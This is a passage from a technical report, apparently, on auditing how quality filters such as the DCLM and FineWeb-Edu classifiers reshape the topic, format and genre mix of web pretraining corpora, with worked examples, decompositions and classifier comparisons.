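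Their wider claim, that quality classifiers like these inevitably reduce diversity, fits poorly with their own figures. DCLM-Baseline is more evenly spread than Common Crawl across the 105 finer categories, and its entropy is slightly higher than CuraWeb's on both sets of categories (CuraWeb has 4.30 and 6.08 bits). The criticism is fair for FineWeb-Edu, but the entropy figures give it almost no support for DCLM-Baseline. These figures deserve some trust because they weaken the argument of the people who published them.

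Entropy has a limitation too, because it does not depend on which categories are large. If games and health swapped shares, the entropy would not change. The DCLM filter lowered topic entropy by only 0.17 bits while moving 20 percentage points of text between topics, so an auditor who wants to know what changed needs the individual shares.

### Why the categories do not line up

The four audits agree on direction wherever their categories can be compared, but their percentages are not interchangeable. The clearest case is "Education", which in WebOrganizer covers pages about schools, training and careers. Someone choosing a single label from Mansour and Heckel's 13 might reasonably put any textbook-like page under Education. Their category could therefore grow much more than the 1.6-fold growth in WebOrganizer's without the two audits contradicting each other.

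Some schemes also mix subject with kind of page. Advertising and Science are alternative labels in the 13-category audit, so an advertisement for a telescope can get only one of them. CuraWeb's list has Online Communities, News and Shopping alongside Games and Health, so a forum thread about chess could go under Online Communities or Games. WebOrganizer would record both the thread's topic and its format. This matters especially for the DCLM filter, because much of its effect shows up in the formats. The CuraWeb comparison places DCLM-Baseline close to ordinary web text with a lot of arts and entertainment. This is accurate for subjects but does not show the shift from shop pages to stories and conversation.

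Wettig and colleagues also counted tokens, whereas the other three audits counted documents. If a corpus has one 9,000-token chapter of a novel and nine shop pages of 1,000 tokens each, fiction is 10% of the documents but 50% of the tokens. The difference is large enough to matter in these corpora, where Mansour and Heckel measured average document lengths of 700 tokens in FineWeb, 1,059 in FineWeb-Edu and 1,235 in DCLM-Baseline. Token shares are a better guide to how much of each kind of writing a model is trained on, while document shares are more useful for judging how many different pages are in its training data.

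Finally, the audits of DCLM-Baseline measure the effects of its whole pipeline, including the filter. DCLM-Baseline has a lower share of advertising than FineWeb, which could be partly due to different cleaning and deduplication. The WebOrganizer experiment supports a role for the filter, since filtering a single pool reduced the share of product pages from 11.5% to 2.8%. However, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap between the released corpora is due to the filter.

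### What cleaning rules remove first

Amplification is measured from the pool, so it doesn't reflect what the cleaning rules had already removed. Several of these rules test for features that whole kinds of text share, even though the rules look crude and neutral.

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared two sets of filtering rules on 39.1 billion web documents. The standard set descends from the rules for DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, and FineWeb's builders used rules from the same family with their original thresholds. The standard set would have kept 12.7 billion documents, about a third. For the second set, Li, Zhou and colleagues dropped five of the standard rules, relaxed three, and exempted pages labelled as mathematics, science or code from the rules entirely. This set kept 34.2 billion documents.

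One of the relaxed rules originally discarded pages where less than 80% of the characters were letters. It is meant to catch garbled text but also catches pages full of formulas, so they lowered the minimum to 26%. Another discarded pages of 50 words or fewer, and they halved that limit. One of the rules they dropped removes pages made up almost entirely of bullet points, which can include well-organised technical outlines.

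The retention figures alone do not establish Li, Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the standard rules throw away too much useful text. They give no breakdown by subject of what those rules would have removed, and their own quality filter then discarded 11 billion of the 34.2 billion documents. Their case about formulas is more convincing because the mechanism is plain. It also affects how to read the amplification table, because Wettig and colleagues cleaned their pool with RefinedWeb's rules, which draw on the same Gopher rules. Science & Technology made up 4.1% of what was left, and the share of formula-heavy pages may well have been higher before cleaning.

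Fiction and poetry may have a similar problem in FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues added three rules of their own, which together removed about 22% of the tokens in a test on one snapshot. The rules drop a page if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters

Song lyrics often have short lines, no end punctuation and a repeated chorus, so many of them would fail all three tests. Much poetry would fail at least one. WebOrganizer counts both as Creative Writing. Penedo and colleagues chose the rules for their effect on benchmark scores and reported how many tokens each rule removed, but not what kinds of writing those tokens came from. If the rules did remove most lyrics, comparing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb would not reveal it, because those lyrics would be missing from both.

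Rules can also remove entire websites. RefinedWeb excluded a list of high-quality sites, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so that developers could add them to a training mix separately. Wettig and colleagues did not apply this list to their pool, but they believe that the DCLM team did. If they are right, their selection can contain Wikipedia pages that DCLM-Baseline lacks, and the selection's 6.9% share of knowledge articles probably overestimates the share in the released corpus.

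## How much of a filter's effect do the shares miss?

An auditor may want to follow content much narrower than any WebOrganizer category, such as discussion of how AI systems behave. Call this content A. Its share of a corpus depends on the size of each category and on how common A is inside it:

share of A = Σ pₖ aₖ

Here pₖ is category k's share of the corpus, and aₖ is the fraction of category k's text that is A. A quality filter can change both, but topic and format labels measure only pₖ. Changes in aₖ come from which texts the filter keeps within category k.

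Some developers control the mix of topics separately from the selection of documents within each topic. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one procedure that sets how much text to take from each WebOrganizer topic. A second procedure then discards the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeats the best documents up to seven times. An auditor could learn nothing about the second procedure from the resulting topic shares.

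### A worked example

The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the share of Science & Technology from 4.1% to 15.8%. The rest of this example is invented. Suppose A makes up 2% of Science & Technology in the pool and 0.2% of everything else, and the filter halves both figures.

| | Pool | Predicted from category shares | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology, share of corpus | 4.1% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
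| A within Science & Technology | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| A elsewhere | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| **A, share of corpus** | **0.274%** | **0.484%** | **0.242%** |

An auditor who sees only the category shares has to assume that A is as common within each category as before. The auditor would then predict 0.158 × 2% + 0.842 × 0.2% = 0.484%, a 1.77-fold rise, but A actually falls by about 12%.

The assumed halving is not extreme. The filter keeps about 15% of the pool overall but 58% of its Science & Technology text. If filtering halves A's share of that category, the filter still keeps 29% of the A text there, about twice the overall rate.

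If the filter made a milder cut, reducing A by 30% in every category, A's share of the corpus would still rise by 24%, because the category where A is most common grew so much. A becomes rarer overall only if the cut exceeds 43%.

For rare content, the category shares set almost no limit on the error. The filter could keep all of A or none of it and make up the difference with other pages from the same categories. The shares would be the same either way, but A's amplification could be anything from 0 to 6.7.

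Social scientists use the Kitagawa decomposition for problems of this kind. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, uses it to separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes within them. In the filtering example, it splits the fall of 0.032 percentage points into three parts:

- +0.211 from the change in category shares, with A as common in each category as it was in the pool
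- −0.137 from the change within categories, with the category shares as they were in the pool
- −0.105 from the interaction, because A became rarer in a category that was also growing

The split depends on which values of aₖ the auditor uses. With the filtered values, the effect of the category shares would be +0.105, not +0.211. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse a conclusion. That would happen here if the filter made A rarer in Science & Technology than elsewhere, because growth in that category's share would then count as lowering A. The pool's values are the natural choice for judging what category shares alone can predict.

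### Rebuilding each selection at random

Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's benchmark gain comes from the category shares. They drew random documents from the pool in the same topic and format proportions as each filter's selection. This reproduces the filter's shares, pₖ, but not its choice among documents with the same topic and format. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 29 billion tokens each and tested them on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU.

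| Training text | Perplexity on the pool | MMLU | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 12.1 | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| **FineWeb-Edu filter's selection** | 14.7 | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| Random, same topics | 12.6 | 32.5 (55%) | 52.4 (29%) |
| Random, same formats | 12.3 | 32.8 (63%) | 52.5 (33%) |
| Random, same topics and formats | 12.9 | 33.2 (73%) | 53.8 (84%) |
| **DCLM filter's selection** | 14.0 | 33.4 | 55.1 |
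| Random, same topics | 12.2 | 31.5 (41%) | 51.8 (9%) |
| Random, same formats | 12.2 | 31.4 (35%) | 52.0 (16%) |
| Random, same topics and formats | 12.5 | 32.0 (56%) | 52.8 (35%) |

The percentages give the fraction of the filter's gain that the random mixture recovered:

recovered = (mixture − pool) / (filter − pool)

For the FineWeb-Edu filter's average, this is (53.8 − 51.6) / (54.2 − 51.6), or 2.2 points out of 2.6. For the DCLM filter, it is 1.2 out of 3.5. The rounded scores give 85% and 34%, close to the published 84% and 35%. (The DCLM filter's 9% and 16% come out as 6% and 11%, which rounding does not fully explain, but little depends on them.)

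Wettig and colleagues conclude that the DCLM filter relies more on picking the right documents within each category. This makes sense, since a page's educational value depends a lot on its subject and type, whereas text that resembles questions and answers can be about anything. They also suggest the filter may respond to properties their labels don't cover, such as misspellings or factual errors.

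Length is another such property. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) compared what the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters select from RefinedWeb. The selected documents averaged 2,500 characters with DCLM and 5,100 with FineWeb-Edu, against about 3,500 in a random sample. Some of this difference could come from the change in formats, since a forum post is usually shorter than a research paper.

Wettig and colleagues do not specify whether their mixtures copied the share of every topic and format pair in the selections or multiplied the topic shares by the format shares, as they did for their benchmark-optimised mixtures. Multiplying would lose any preference for particular combinations, such as science tutorials over science product pages. If they multiplied the shares, a closer match might have recovered more of the gain.

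### What the perplexities add

The models trained on the filters' selections predict ordinary web text worse than the model trained on the pool. Wettig and colleagues measured this on about a billion tokens held out from the pool. Perplexity rose from 12.1 to 14.7 for the FineWeb-Edu filter and to 14.0 for the DCLM filter. The models trained on the random mixtures stayed much closer to the pool model, at 12.9 and 12.5.

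Applying the recovery formula to these figures gives 31% for the FineWeb-Edu filter (0.8 out of 2.6) and 21% for the DCLM filter (0.4 out of 1.9). So the mixture that recovered 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benchmark gain reproduced less than a third of its effect on perplexity. Wettig and colleagues infer that filtering individual documents is "a far stronger intervention" on the training text than changing the category shares.

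The perplexities are also no evidence that the FineWeb-Edu filter is less selective within categories. The gap between selection and mixture is 1.8 for that filter and 1.5 for the DCLM filter. Category shares describe the FineWeb-Edu filter's effect less completely than the 84% alone suggests.

In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues held the category shares fixed. They took the topic-and-format mixture they had optimised for MMLU and HellaSwag, and filled each category either at random or with the documents that a filter scored highest.

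| How each category was filled | Perplexity on the pool | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.6 | 54.6 |
| By FineWeb-Edu filter score | 13.8 | 56.2 |
| By DCLM filter score | 13.7 | 56.1 |

All three training sets were meant to have the same shares, so the differences come mainly from selection within categories. Selection with the FineWeb-Edu filter adds 1.6 points to the average here, compared with 0.4 in the reconstruction experiment (54.2 against 53.8). Selection with the DCLM filter adds 1.5 points, compared with 2.3. The two gains are now nearly equal, which suggests that the 84% and 35% depend partly on the mix of categories in which Wettig and colleagues measured them.

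A model will predict pages worse if it was trained on fewer like them, whether the filter removed misspelled or badly formatted pages or stories or opinions of a certain kind. Perplexity therefore does not identify what changed within the categories.

### How noisy are the percentages?

Two models trained on the same corpus will get slightly different scores if they start from different random weights or the documents come in a different order. Wettig and colleagues appear to have trained only one model on each training set. Each of their recovery percentages is one small difference divided by another, which magnifies this noise.

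Scores on individual benchmarks can vary a lot at this scale. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 billion parameters on each of 25 corpora. On most tasks, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora. Scores can also vary within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of models of that size.

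Averages over many benchmarks are steadier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages of 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7 for three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on ten benchmarks that include all nine of those above. But the three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so the spread of these averages understates the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three complete runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, with averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 and so a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The model and tasks differ from those of Wettig and colleagues, so this figure is only a rough guide.

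If each average has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of a recovered fraction R is approximately

σ √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) / (filter − pool)

With σ = 0.25, this gives 84% ± 13 points for the FineWeb-Edu filter and 35% ± 9 for the DCLM filter. The 49-point gap is about three standard deviations, so it is probably real. With σ = 0.5, it would be only 1.6 standard deviations and could easily be partly noise. The gap on MMLU is much less certain, at 17 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations even with σ = 0.25.

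The results for topics and formats are also a reason for caution. For the FineWeb-Edu filter, matching topics recovered 29% of the average gain and matching formats 33%, but matching both recovered 84%, well above the sum of 62%. On MMLU, the separate figures add up to 118%, but matching both recovered 73%. Topics and formats may interact differently on different benchmarks, or the pattern could be noise. Training each mixture three or four times would help to settle this, and each run takes 183 GPU-hours.

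### Why similar scores do not mean similar text

A benchmark tests a narrow set of abilities, and many different training sets can produce the same score. Most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain comes from school science. Scores rose by 9.7 points on ARC-Easy and 8.3 on ARC-Challenge, which together account for three-quarters of the net gain over the nine benchmarks. A random draw with nearly four times the pool's share of Science & Technology could recover most of that gain even if its science pages were quite different from those the filter chose.

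A random mixture with the same category shares as the filter's real selection would contain about twice as much of the invented content A. In 30 billion tokens, the mixture would have about 145 million tokens of A and the real selection 73 million. That difference is 0.24% of the text and would probably not show up in the results of a science test.

Such a difference might still affect a model's dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. None of the nine benchmarks measures dispositions, so recovering 84% of a benchmark gain is no evidence that a mixture would recover 84% of a filter's effect on behaviour.

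Benchmark gains are also a poor guide to the selected text. According to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that training on pages chosen by a filter like DCLM's does not necessarily make a model better at predicting the filter's reference set. Benchmark accuracy can improve even when this prediction does not, because the selected pages resemble only part of the reference set.

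The DCLM filter's low recovery figure suggests that the filter's choices within categories matter for benchmarks, but those choices could concern spelling, length or tone without changing how common A is. To find out, an auditor would have to measure aₖ directly by running a detector for A on samples from both the pool and the filter's selection.

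## What can be learned by comparing classifier scores?

A quality filter scores every document before anyone decides how many to keep. An auditor can use these scores to see how a filter treats kinds of text for which WebOrganizer has no category. The auditor collects a sample of the text, such as stories with AI characters, runs the filter on it, and counts how many documents score high enough to be kept.

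Classifiers can also compare whole corpora. A source classifier learns to predict which corpus a text came from. The more accurate its predictions, the more the corpora must differ, but finding out how they differ takes further tests.

### Putting both filters on one scale

The DCLM filter outputs a probability and the FineWeb-Edu filter predicts a rating from 0 to 5, so their raw scores are not comparable. Rescaling both to the same range would not help, because scores can cluster in different parts of it. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored pages from a 2024 crawl with the DCLM filter and a faster imitation of the FineWeb-Edu filter. For English-language websites, the median score was 0.0005 with the DCLM filter and 0.203 with the imitation. A score of 0.1 would put a site in the top tenth by the DCLM filter but in the bottom half by the imitation.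 The low DCLM scores make sense because Li and colleagues trained that filter to separate a reference set from ordinary web pages.

Percentiles solve the problem:

1. Score a large random sample of the pool with both filters.
2. Score the labelled sample with both filters.
3. Replace each score in the labelled sample with the percentage of pool text that scores lower.

Whichever filter produced the score, a story at the 92nd percentile is kept if the cutoff is the top 10% of the pool and removed if it is the top 5%. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used coarser percentile ranks to build a corpus at NVIDIA. They ranked documents by each of three quality classifiers, divided each ranking into 20 buckets of about 5%, and gave every document the highest of its three bucket numbers.

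A page's percentile depends on the pool it is ranked against. In Ostendorff's sample, the DCLM filter gave non-English sites a median score of 0.289, compared with 0.0005 for English ones. In a mixed-language pool, non-English pages would fill many of the top places, and an English story would rank lower with the same score. Percentiles for these two filters should therefore come from a cleaned English pool. The labelled sample should also go through the same extraction tool as the pool, in case the filter responds to leftover menus or line breaks.

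The sample should also come from many websites, because pages from one site tend to score alike. For each of ten classifiers, Ostendorff found that 43% to 62% of the variance in page scores lay between websites. If a fraction ρ of the variance lies between sites, n pages taken m per site give about as much information about the average score as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) pages from separate sites. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 stories taken ten per site give about as much information as 180 stories from separate sites.

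### From amplification to a retention curve

A retention curve plots a category's retention rate against how strict the cut is. Since amplification is the retention rate divided by the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps,

retention rate = amplification × fraction of the pool kept

Each amplification that Wettig and colleagues published therefore gives one point on a retention curve. They kept 15% of the pool, and Creative Writing had an amplification of 2.9 under the DCLM filter and 0.7 under the FineWeb-Edu filter, so about 43% of it survived the DCLM filter and about 10% survived the FineWeb-Edu filter. The pool contained 3.8 billion tokens of creative writing. The DCLM filter nearly tripled creative writing's share but kept only about 1.6 billion of those tokens, less than half, and the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 0.4 billion.

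Knowing how much of a category a filter keeps at one cut gives little information about other cuts. It does set an upper limit for stricter cuts, which cannot keep more of the category than a looser one. If the DCLM filter kept only 10% of this pool, as in DCLM-Baseline, it would keep at most 43% of the creative writing, so the amplification would be at most 4.3. If the other filter kept 9%, as in FineWeb-Edu, its amplification would be at most about 1.1. There is no useful lower limit, because all the surviving creative writing might have scored just above the 15% cut. A tighter DCLM cut would probably amplify creative writing even more, but the published shares do not establish this.

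Nobody seems to have published retention curves, or even score distributions by category, for these two filters. The closest finding is in *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus that IBM built from FineWeb. It reports that quality scores in science, education, technology and medicine were distributed differently from those in the corpus as a whole, and that IBM trained a separate classifier to recognise each of the four categories. Producing retention curves would only require sorting and counting documents in the pool that Wettig and colleagues released, which includes each document's topic, format and scores from both filters.

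### Why average scores mislead

Average scores cannot replace the curve, because a strict filter keeps only the upper tail of each distribution, and two categories with the same average can have very different tails.

Suppose a hypothetical filter's scores follow a bell curve in the pool, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Interviews and essays are two small categories that both average 53, but the standard deviation is 5 for interviews and 10 for essays.

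| Minimum score | Pool kept | Interviews kept | Essays kept | Amplification, interviews | Amplification, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 57.9% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 53 | 38.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 58 | 21.2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| 63 | 9.7% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.24 | 1.64 |

At the strictest cutoff, which is about as strict as those used for the released corpora, the filter keeps seven times as large a share of the essays as of the interviews. The averages do not show this difference. Average percentiles are slightly worse, because they wrongly rank interviews (61) above essays (58).

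The filter's effect on interviews also reverses, from amplifying them at a minimum score of 53 to suppressing them at 58. So anyone who claims that a filter is "biased against" a kind of text needs to give the threshold, and an audit at one threshold may not apply to a corpus built at another.

DCLM scores are heavily skewed. Across Ostendorff's English-language sites, the mean was 0.041, about 80 times the median. A category's average DCLM score therefore depends mostly on its highest-scoring pages, and a few more such pages can raise it a lot.

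### How far do the two filters agree?

If both filters picked roughly the same documents, an auditor could study one and apply the results to the other. In fact, they mostly pick different ones. Su and colleagues ran both on a 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl and found 11.4 million documents that at least one filter rated as high quality:

| Rated high quality by | Documents | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
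| Both filters | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DCLM filter only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

The DCLM filter also chose 22% of the documents that the FineWeb-Edu filter chose, and the FineWeb-Edu filter chose 16% of the DCLM filter's.

Su and colleagues report that, across 13 snapshots, the FineWeb-Edu filter selected 8% of tokens and the DCLM filter 11%. If roughly the same percentages hold for documents in the 2021 snapshot, chance alone would lead the DCLM filter to select about 11% of the documents that the FineWeb-Edu filter selected. The observed overlap is 22%, twice what chance would produce.

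Some of the extra agreement arises because both filters amplify the same categories, such as knowledge articles and academic writing. If the filters selected pages independently within each category, their expected overlap would be Σ qₖrₖ / pₖ times the chance level, where pₖ is category k's share of the pool and qₖ and rₖ are its shares of the two selections. The WebOrganizer shares give a factor of about 1.3 for topics and about 1.3 for formats. If the two effects multiply, the combined factor is about 1.7, which would account for most of the observed doubling. This calculation is rough because the WebOrganizer pool and cut differ from those of Su and colleagues, but it suggests that among pages of the same topic and format, two filters agree only a little more often than chance about which to keep.

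The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters selected largely separate sets of text, but models trained on them had similar average scores. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on each filter's selection, mixed with a fixed set of other text. The average scores on ten benchmarks were 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu and 58.4 for DCLM.

Ostendorff's evidence seems to show even less agreement but is harder to interpret. Ostendorff compared how twelve classifiers ranked the same 462,494 documents, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ostendorff describes the DCLM filter as "largely orthogonal" to the other quality classifiers, meaning that its ranking is mostly unrelated to theirs. The DCLM filter's correlation with a quality classifier from NVIDIA was −0.46.

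That negative value may come largely from language. About half of the sampled websites were not in English, and the DCLM filter scored these much higher than the English ones, while the NVIDIA classifier scored them lower. The two would therefore disagree about the whole sample even if they agreed about every English page. Ostendorff shows the same effect with a measure of how central a site is in the network of web links. Its correlation with DCLM scores was −0.08 over all sites but +0.06 over English ones. The overlap figures from Su and colleagues are better evidence of how much the classifiers agree, because they come from English text and count agreement near the top of the ranking, where the filters make their selections.

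### Guessing which corpus a text came from

Mansour and Heckel asked how easily a source classifier can tell web corpora apart. They took a language model with 160 million parameters, replaced its last layer with one that outputs the name of a corpus, and trained it on 160 million tokens from each. They then tested it on 8,192 new texts per corpus. It told FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline apart with an accuracy of 85.2%, when guessing would give 33%. With two corpora at a time, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

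| Corpora | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline | 99.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline | 98.5% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 78.1% |

The pairwise scores explain the three-way result. If the classifier recognised 99% of DCLM-Baseline texts and 78% of each of the other two kinds, its accuracy would be (99 + 78 + 78) / 3 = 85%.

The classifier may be distinguishing DCLM-Baseline from the other two corpora by its formatting, so its content is not necessarily very different from theirs. Mansour and Heckel point out that resiliparse, the tool that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text, very often inserts blank lines between sentences. A classifier can recognise this pattern without using any of the words.

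The differences in category shares also seem too small to explain such high accuracy. For two corpora sampled equally, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between them. The two filters' selections from the WebOrganizer pool are 31 points apart in topic and 30 in format, so a classifier given only a page's topic, or only its format, could tell them apart at most about 65% of the time. Most of the gap between 65% and 98.5% must come from differences within categories, the combination of topic and format, and pipeline effects such as the blank lines.

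### What is left when the formatting goes

To find out what their classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel altered texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained it again. In three of the tests, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every text while preserving its length and content.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, layout kept | 83.2% |
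| Rewritten freely | 79.5% |
| Original without line breaks, list markers or extra spaces | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with formatting only where needed | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Removing the formatting erased 15 of the 37 points by which the classifier had beaten chance. Changing the wording while keeping the layout reduced its lead by only four. Two machine learning researchers who tried the same task on the original texts averaged 63%. They judged only 50 texts from each corpus, so that figure could easily be off by several points, but they were clearly far behind the classifier.

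C4 and FineWeb are a useful test because they contain similar mixes of subjects, as the 13-category audit showed. A classifier can therefore reach 87% accuracy even when two corpora differ little in broad content.

The tests did not remove every clue unrelated to content. The median text has 253 tokens in C4 and 410 in FineWeb, and the rewriting instructions preserved this difference. The word-count test used a much simpler method than the others, so its score of 63.5% is a minimum for how well a classifier could tell the datasets apart by vocabulary.

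Vocabulary is the most useful of these clues to an auditor, because word frequencies ignore layout and anyone can look up which words differ. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the word frequencies of C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu match those of several benchmarks. Their measure is −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) is its frequency in the corpus. A lower value means a closer match. FineWeb-Edu matched best on four tests of school science and similar knowledge, DCLM-Baseline on two tests about social and everyday situations, and C4 on two other tests of common sense. Five random subsets of each corpus gave nearly identical values, so sampling does not explain these differences. The differences are consistent with the WebOrganizer shares, although they too reflect each corpus's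 whole pipeline.

Nobody seems to have repeated the formatting tests on DCLM-Baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 99% would remain without the blank lines. To find out, an auditor could collect pages that appear in both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb and train a source classifier on the two versions. Because the pages would be the same, any accuracy above 50% would have to come from extraction and cleaning, or from edits between crawls. The auditor could then extract both corpora from the original HTML with the same tool and train a second classifier to compare them.

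The formatting matters when auditing a training set because models learn it. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three models, one trained on RefinedWeb, one on DCLM-Baseline and one on FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained only on the corpora identified the source of 89.2% of the generated texts, almost the same as its 89.8% on real ones. Differences between pipelines can also distort comparisons of perplexity. Small models trained on other corpora had perplexities between 45 and 57 on DCLM-Baseline, compared with 32 for a model trained on it. Unfamiliar line breaks may explain part of that gap.

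### Reading an accuracy figure

FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu share an extraction tool and cleaning rules, so the 78% accuracy for this pair reflects the filter. It is lower than the figures for DCLM-Baseline partly because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, which makes perfect accuracy impossible.

Suppose the subset contains a fraction f of the corpus, and a classifier somehow knows exactly which texts are in it. Its best strategy is to label those texts as the subset and everything else as the full corpus. It then gets every text drawn from the subset right. It gets a text drawn from the full corpus wrong whenever that text also happens to be in the subset, which occurs with probability f. Half of the test texts come from each source, so

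maximum accuracy = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − f) = 1 − f/2

FineWeb-Edu contains about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, which puts the ceiling at about 96%. The test counted documents, and those in FineWeb-Edu are longer on average, so the true ceiling is closer to 97%.

The source classifier's 78% accuracy is well below this ceiling. Scoring each text with the FineWeb-Edu filter itself would come close to the ceiling, so the 78% understates how different the two corpora are. An accuracy of a implies a total variation distance of at least 2a − 1, which here is 56 points. This is larger than the shifts the FineWeb-Edu filter caused in the WebOrganizer pool, 36 points for topics and 31 for formats, though the cut there was looser. As with the perplexities, much of the filter's effect seems not to show up in the category shares. The accuracy alone does not show whether the rest is a difference in vocabulary, tone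 or length.

A better source classifier can also score higher on the same corpora. In one comparison of C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the standard classifier scored 73%, and one based on a model with 8 billion parameters scored 82%. A classifier's accuracy therefore sets a lower bound on how different the corpora are.

Mansour and Heckel warn that classifier accuracy can also understate the difference between two corpora that draw on the same sources in different proportions. Suppose one corpus is 70% news and 30% fiction, and another is 30% news and 70% fiction, with the same kinds of articles and stories in both. The best possible classifier assigns all news to the first corpus and all fiction to the second, and is right 70% of the time. That is well below the 87% for C4 and FineWeb, yet 40% of the text would have to change from news to fiction to turn the first corpus into the second. An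 auditor who ranked pairs of corpora by accuracy would therefore place the difference between C4 and FineWeb, which is largely a matter of line breaks, above this shift from news to fiction.

Rare content barely affects the accuracy. If stories about AI make up 0.3% of a corpus, deleting them all lets a classifier tell the new corpus from the old with at most 50.15% accuracy, which is 0.15 points above chance. Mansour and Heckel gained 0.82 points, more than five times that margin, just by quadrupling their classifier's training data.

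## What do samples labelled by genre add?

WebOrganizer's labels are based on a language model's judgement, which Wettig and colleagues did not test against people's. Corpus linguists instead had people sort tens of thousands of web pages by genre, then trained classifiers to reproduce those decisions. An auditor who uses these classifiers can look up how often they agree with human readers and how often human readers agree with each other.

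### Registers and the CORE scheme

A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as reporting news or arguing on a forum. According to Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, the situation defines the register, and a classifier can detect it from the wording that suits the situation. The term "genre" comes from discourse analysis, but people who build classifiers use it interchangeably with "register".

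Egbert, Biber and Davies introduced the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) in 2015. Builders of earlier collections had usually picked a list of genres and looked for pages to match, and classifiers trained on those pages performed poorly on ordinary web crawls. The CORE team instead collected pages through Google searches for very common three-word phrases, which gave them close to a random sample. Four crowd workers then used a decision tree to classify each page into eight main registers and 44 subregisters.

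Later researchers dropped the rare and poorly defined categories. Henriksson and colleagues use a version with nine main registers and 16 subregisters, which makes 25 labels in all. Some papers mistakenly give 25 as the number of subregisters. The last column of the table shows how common each register is in the English part of HPLT v2, a large web corpus.

| Main register | Subregisters | English HPLT v2 |
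|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article; research article; description of a thing or person; FAQ; legal terms | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News report; sports report; narrative blog | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell; news and opinion blog or editorial | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | – | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Review; opinion blog; religious blog or sermon; advice | 5.4% |
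| Machine-translated | – | 3.3% |
| How-to or instructions | Recipe | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | – | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interview | 0.2% |
| Several labels | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

A page can belong to a main register without fitting any of its subregisters. Henriksson and colleagues cite a page that urges people to avoid meat on Mondays, which is clearly persuasion but sells nothing and is not an editorial. A page can also be a hybrid that belongs to several registers. One Swedish page starts with the writer's breakfast before a day of berry-picking and ends with a recipe for the scrambled eggs. The two registers occupy separate parts of that page, whereas in many blogs opinion and narrative are mixed throughout.

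### How HPLT v2 got its labels

Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues describe the corpus in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). They took text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive and labelled it with an existing classifier. Henriksson and colleagues had built that classifier by taking XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a language model pre-trained on 100 languages, and training it further on hand-labelled pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish.

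The classifier gives each of the 25 labels its own probability, and these do not have to add up to 1. WebOrganizer's format probabilities do, and each page gets exactly one format. Here, an English page gets every label that scores above 0.4, so a page with 0.7 for Narrative and 0.5 for Opinion gets both, and a page with nothing above 0.4 gets none. A higher threshold would produce fewer pages with several labels and more with none, so register shares are only comparable between corpora if the auditor used the same threshold for all of them. HPLT v2 includes the probabilities, so anyone can apply a different threshold.

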